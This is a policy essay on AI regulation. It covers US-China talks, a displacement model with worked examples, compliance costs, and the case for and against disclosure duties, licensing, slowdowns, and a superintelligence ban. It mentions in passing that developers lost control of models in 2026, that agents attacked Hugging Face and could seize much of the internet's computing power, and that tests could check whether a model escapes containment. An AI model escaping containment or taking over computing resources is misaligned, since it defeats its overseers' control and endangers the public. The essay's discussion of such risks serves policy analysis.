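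Trump explicitly opposes binding limits. On the day of the meeting, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*). He also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he may have meant national rules. Xi has called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control. These proposals are more favorable to regulation, but they do not include an offer to slow down, and China continues to build its own chips and frontier models.

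The warning channel could still make a later agreement safer, because one country could explain a suspicious event before the other responded. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their strategic missiles. Scher and colleagues also begin their path to a treaty with joint declarations and better communication. In their plan, the United States and China would next notify each other before large training runs, and would negotiate a ban only after that. Bessent did not mention any such notifications in his account of the Shenzhen talks.

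## How strict a limit should be when some will not comply

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it, so for now any limit will cover some developers and miss others. Such a limit can make the covered developers safer and still raise total risk, if it drives enough of their work to people who take fewer precautions. How strict it should be therefore depends partly on how much work would move and where it would go.

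### A model of displacement

Suppose a rule cuts the risk from each unit of covered activity by a fraction r. A fraction x of that activity moves to developers outside the rule, where each unit carries m times its original risk. If a covered unit used to carry a risk of 1, its average risk is now

(1 − x) × (1 − r) + x × m

Total risk falls only if this is below 1, which means

x < r / (m − 1 + r)

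Suppose there are 100 units of activity, each carrying one unit of risk, and a rule covers 80 of them. The rule halves the risk of activity that stays covered (r = 0.5), while activity that moves outside the rule becomes twice as risky as it was before (m = 2). Total risk falls from 100 to 60 if nothing moves, and to 72 if 10 per cent of the covered activity moves. If a third moves, total risk stays at 100.

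When a third of the developers a regulator supervises move out of its reach, the risk from those that remain falls from 80 to about 27, while the risk from everyone else rises from 20 to about 73. The regulator might not notice the increase. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based AI rules tend to fail in this way, because the harm reappears where officials are not measuring it.

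Stricter rules also give developers more reason to leave. The table assumes that x is half of r, so a rule that removes all the risk from covered activity drives half of that activity outside its coverage. The last column assumes that only half as much activity leaves.

| Cut in risk per covered unit | Total risk, outsiders twice as dangerous | Total risk, outsiders equally dangerous | Total risk, outsiders twice as dangerous but half as much moves |
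|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92.5 | 82.5 | 86 |
| 50% | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| 75% | 92.5 | 62.5 | 66 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

When developers outside the rule are more dangerous than others and the rule shifts a lot of development to them, a moderate rule works best and the strictest one is useless. The strictest rule is best if those outsiders are no more dangerous than anyone else, or if the government can halve the shift, for example by controlling chips. Displacement is therefore a reason to weaken a rule only when the government cannot reduce it.

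The rule also has direct costs, such as staff time and delayed products. If these come to c per covered unit, measured on the same scale as risk, the rule is worthwhile when

x < (r − c) / (m − 1 + r)

If c is 0.25, the share that can move before the rule does more harm than good falls from 33 to about 17 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about how to compare a late medicine with a possible catastrophe, which is much harder than the algebra.

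### Evidence on displacement and compliance costs

There is little direct evidence of how much AI development moves, so people use evidence from other fields. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies whether companies that raised money by selling digital tokens turned to Europe after American regulators became stricter in July 2017. Buyers anywhere could take part online, so a sale was easy to move. A frontier developer is much harder to move because it has data centres, thousands of staff and large customers. A small team that fine-tunes published models on rented chips is more like a token seller.

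Developers may also give up instead of moving. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, describes both "regulatory flight" from strict regions and systems that nobody builds because the legal duties are too heavy. In the earlier example, if 10 per cent of covered activity moves and another 10 per cent stops, total risk falls to 68 instead of 72, but the benefits of the abandoned work are also lost.

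People break bans most when a substitute is free and easy to reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner. In 69 per cent of their organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools the employer had prohibited. A single employee is enough for an organisation to count, so this figure is not an estimate of x.

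In AI, Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not import, and American customers became more interested in open models after the June restrictions. But most of the largest American developers signed the European code rather than give up the European market. On this evidence, x is probably small for companies with a lot to lose in the regulated market and large for anyone who can switch suppliers quickly.

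Estimates of compliance costs are no better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will move development to places with little oversight, and the claim that every dollar spent on safety paperwork is a dollar taken from research. It also cites a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. That report applied a 17 per cent overhead to all AI spending. The researchers who produced the 17 per cent figure replied that it was an upper estimate and applied only to high-risk systems, which are a small share of AI systems. The report's estimate also predates the Act's duties for frontier models.

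If a frontier company with $60 billion in annual revenue employed 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each per year, it would spend $25 million a year, or roughly 0.04 per cent of its revenue. The same team would cost a company with $40 million in revenue more than half of that revenue, which is a good reason for exempting small developers or paying some of their costs.

Delay probably sets a company back much more than paying for staff does. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that holding back Mythos from February to June 2026 had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's share prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Both are the company's own statements about its sacrifices. When Anthropic announced a further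 delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, its shares rose by about 7 per cent, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

### The main positions

President Trump refused a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). People who want few or no binding limits argue that the worst harms are still speculative, while losing the lead would put the most powerful technology in the hands of a government not bound by American law. They also fear that early rules will stop useful products before anyone knows what they could do. The main weakness of this position is that it takes the danger from foreign rivals much more seriously than the danger from companies at home. A lead offers little protection if the developers who hold it cannot control their own models, and several leading developers lost control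 of theirs in 2026.

Disclosure duties suit legislators who do not yet know which dangers are real. In June 2025 Amodei proposed a national standard requiring developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that companies might otherwise stop publishing this information as their models became more powerful. Disclosure costs developers little, so requiring it drives almost none of them away, and it gives legislators evidence for later rules.

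Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, object that a weak law can do as much harm as none. It makes the industry look regulated, and if it also overrides state laws, states cannot go further. Their example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support. Campaigners had wanted to ban police use, but the law provided for optional audits. Anthropic moved beyond disclosure a year after Amodei's proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that politics was moving too slowly for the technology, and he pointed to Mythos as proof that the risks had become real.

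Mandatory standards go further because a developer can fail them. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments help develop safety standards, make them binding and give an authority the power to enforce them. They would reserve licences for the most dangerous work. A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a new drug. They thought a licence to develop one might be necessary too, because someone can steal a model before release and a company can use it internally without selling it. American rules offer precedents by requiring special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who handle the most dangerous germs.

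The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a version of this, Anthropic's June 2026 framework. Independent testers would examine models for four dangers, and an agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

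Anderljung and colleagues raised several of the objections themselves. Premature rules can make bad practices hard to change, hold back safety research and strengthen established companies, and officials with too little expertise may come to rely on the industry they regulate. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another for itself.

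Supporters of a coordinated slowdown think that testing finished models is not enough when the models improve faster than the tests. Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter in July 2026, and Amodei argued for one two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet's computing power. He thought a delay that gave researchers an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that the same delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

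His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into principles for legislation. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a new generation normally takes 180 days and all work on the next one stopped during the wait, progress would slow by a quarter to a third. The real effect would be smaller, since people could keep working with older models. OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

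Critics raise two objections to the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when its delayed training run was due to begin or when it actually begins. A law with outside inspectors would address both objections better than a voluntary pledge.

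In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the plan is too weak. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

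If no one knows how to control a superintelligent system and a single failure could be permanent, it follows that building one should be banned. In that case, no one gains by building it first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently in the United States, and MIRI's treaty would do so worldwide. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz notes that this leaves open whether Amodei would accept an indefinite pause if every country joined.

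In the displacement model, a ban needs strong enforcement to reduce risk. With r at 1, total risk falls only if x, the share of activity that moves to outsiders, is below 1/m. If outsiders are ten times as dangerous (m = 10), the ban stops reducing risk once a tenth of the activity moves. The model also adds risks together, which overstates the benefit of a leaky ban if one superintelligence anywhere would be fatal. Stopping nine out of ten developers might then only delay the disaster, though the delay could still be useful.

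| Position | Size of the risk | Share of developers within reach | Lead of those who comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no binding limits | Smaller than the danger of falling behind | Too small for rules to help | Short and easy to lose |
| Disclosure duties | Uncertain | The largest companies at home | Hardly affected |
| Standards or licences | Large for a few models | Most of those able to build such models | Long enough for testing |
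| Coordinated slowdown | Large, but manageable with more time | The leading companies first, other countries later | Several months, or rivals slow down too |
| Ban on superintelligence | Catastrophic | Eventually everyone able to build it | Irrelevant, since nobody gains by winning |

### Whether limits only handicap the law-abiding

In the example, 20 units of activity were outside the rule from the start, but that is no reason to leave the other 80 unrestricted. Opponents often argue that a limit will hold back only people who obey the law. This counts against the limit only if the rule makes outsiders do more or if law-abiding developers protect the public from them.

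Both claims are plausible for hacking. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, many have weak safeguards, and defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. A six-month ban on strong closed models could therefore leave hospitals and banks worse off, unless it exempted defenders.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from enormous training runs. Few people outside the law can gather 8,000 H100-equivalents for a year, so if a rule restricted the companies that can, few others could take their place. The main exception is China, where the question is how quickly developers would catch up.

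Let L be the leader's advantage in months, D the delay that a rule causes, and f the share of that delay that the follower also suffers. The remaining lead is

L − D × (1 − f)

If a leader with a six-month lead is delayed by six months, the lead disappears if the follower keeps its speed (f = 0). If the follower loses half as much time as the leader (f = 0.5), three months of the lead remain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that f is well above zero. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They gain by distilling American models, reading papers, copying methods that others have tested and, in some cases, stealing secrets.

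According to the analysis, the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if companies had to give up some of their computing power or stop using AI to automate research. If they only had to hold finished models back for longer, it would keep roughly the same lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. These are forecasts, but they weaken the claim that any American rule would give China the lead.

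However, ChinaTalk acknowledges that withholding models from release does not slow the growth of abilities inside the company. The kind of slowdown that best protects the lead may therefore do the least to prevent losses of control in the laboratory like those of 2026.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that now bears his name. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. He recommended options that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

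This matters most when one of the possible mistakes is permanent. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth 500. Releasing it at once is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

on average. If six months of testing would reveal any danger and cost 10 of the benefits, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Waiting still wins, at 56, if the tests catch only half of the dangerous models. But if the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after only 50 of harm, immediate release would be worth 85 and testing first would no longer pay. A government can therefore reasonably demand more before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers a service that it can switch off.

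Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rule that delays thousands of harmless medical tools to stop one dangerous model may cause more deaths than it prevents, so the limit should cover as few harmless projects as possible.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have required audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those duties and the freeze on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Three years is long enough for the compute needed for an ability to fall by a factor of 27 to 1,000, if it falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year.

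The drawback of an expiry date is that a rule can lapse because Congress is busy. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills that cleared a House committee had reached the floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". A compulsory yearly review, which Anthropic has proposed for its thresholds, keeps the rule in force while legislators reconsider it. A review is safer for duties that prevent irreversible harm, while an expiry date suits those that mainly impose paperwork.

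Legislators can also agree in advance on what evidence would bring stricter duties into force. For example, a company might have to stop training if independent testers found that its model could escape from a secure test environment. This can make agreement easier, because a sceptic who expects the tests to find nothing gives up little by accepting the condition. But somebody other than the company has to run the tests. Embedded evaluators could do this if they had the access companies promised them. Mowshowitz reports that they have received less, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

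Regulatory sandboxes let a developer test a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it. That is good evidence that investors liked the scheme, but not that the products became safer. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, in which participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from fines but must still pay for harm they cause to others.

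For frontier models, a sandbox would need much better containment than the tests that went wrong in 2026. For small developers, its main benefit may be that fewer of them would move their work out of auditors' sight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where auditors can see it, although people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. Someone fine-tuning a model out of curiosity would have little reason to refuse free computing power.

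### Detailed rules or broad principles

After choosing how strict a limit should be, a legislator must still decide how precisely to word it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that companies must test for dangerous abilities by a particular method. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to satisfy their wording rather than their purpose. Principles can be applied to new dangers, but companies are less sure what they must do and enforcement costs more.

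Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and adding rules as experts learn what works. They assume that developers know the most about safety methods but cannot be trusted to put the public first, that officials are better at judging a company's plan than at writing one, and that large developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. If any of these assumptions is wrong, they would accept more detailed rules.

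Supervision is the weak point, because the European AI Office is short of specialists and a company with good lawyers can argue for a long time about what "safe" means. Some duties can be precise from the start, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a requirement to keep records of training compute.

The right mixture also depends on who has to comply. A regulator can discuss a broad principle with ten frontier companies, but not with ten thousand people who fine-tune models. A short rule with a clear exemption is fairer to those people and easier for them to obey. The rule could exempt anyone who uses less than a given amount of compute, unless they publish a model with one of a few named abilities.
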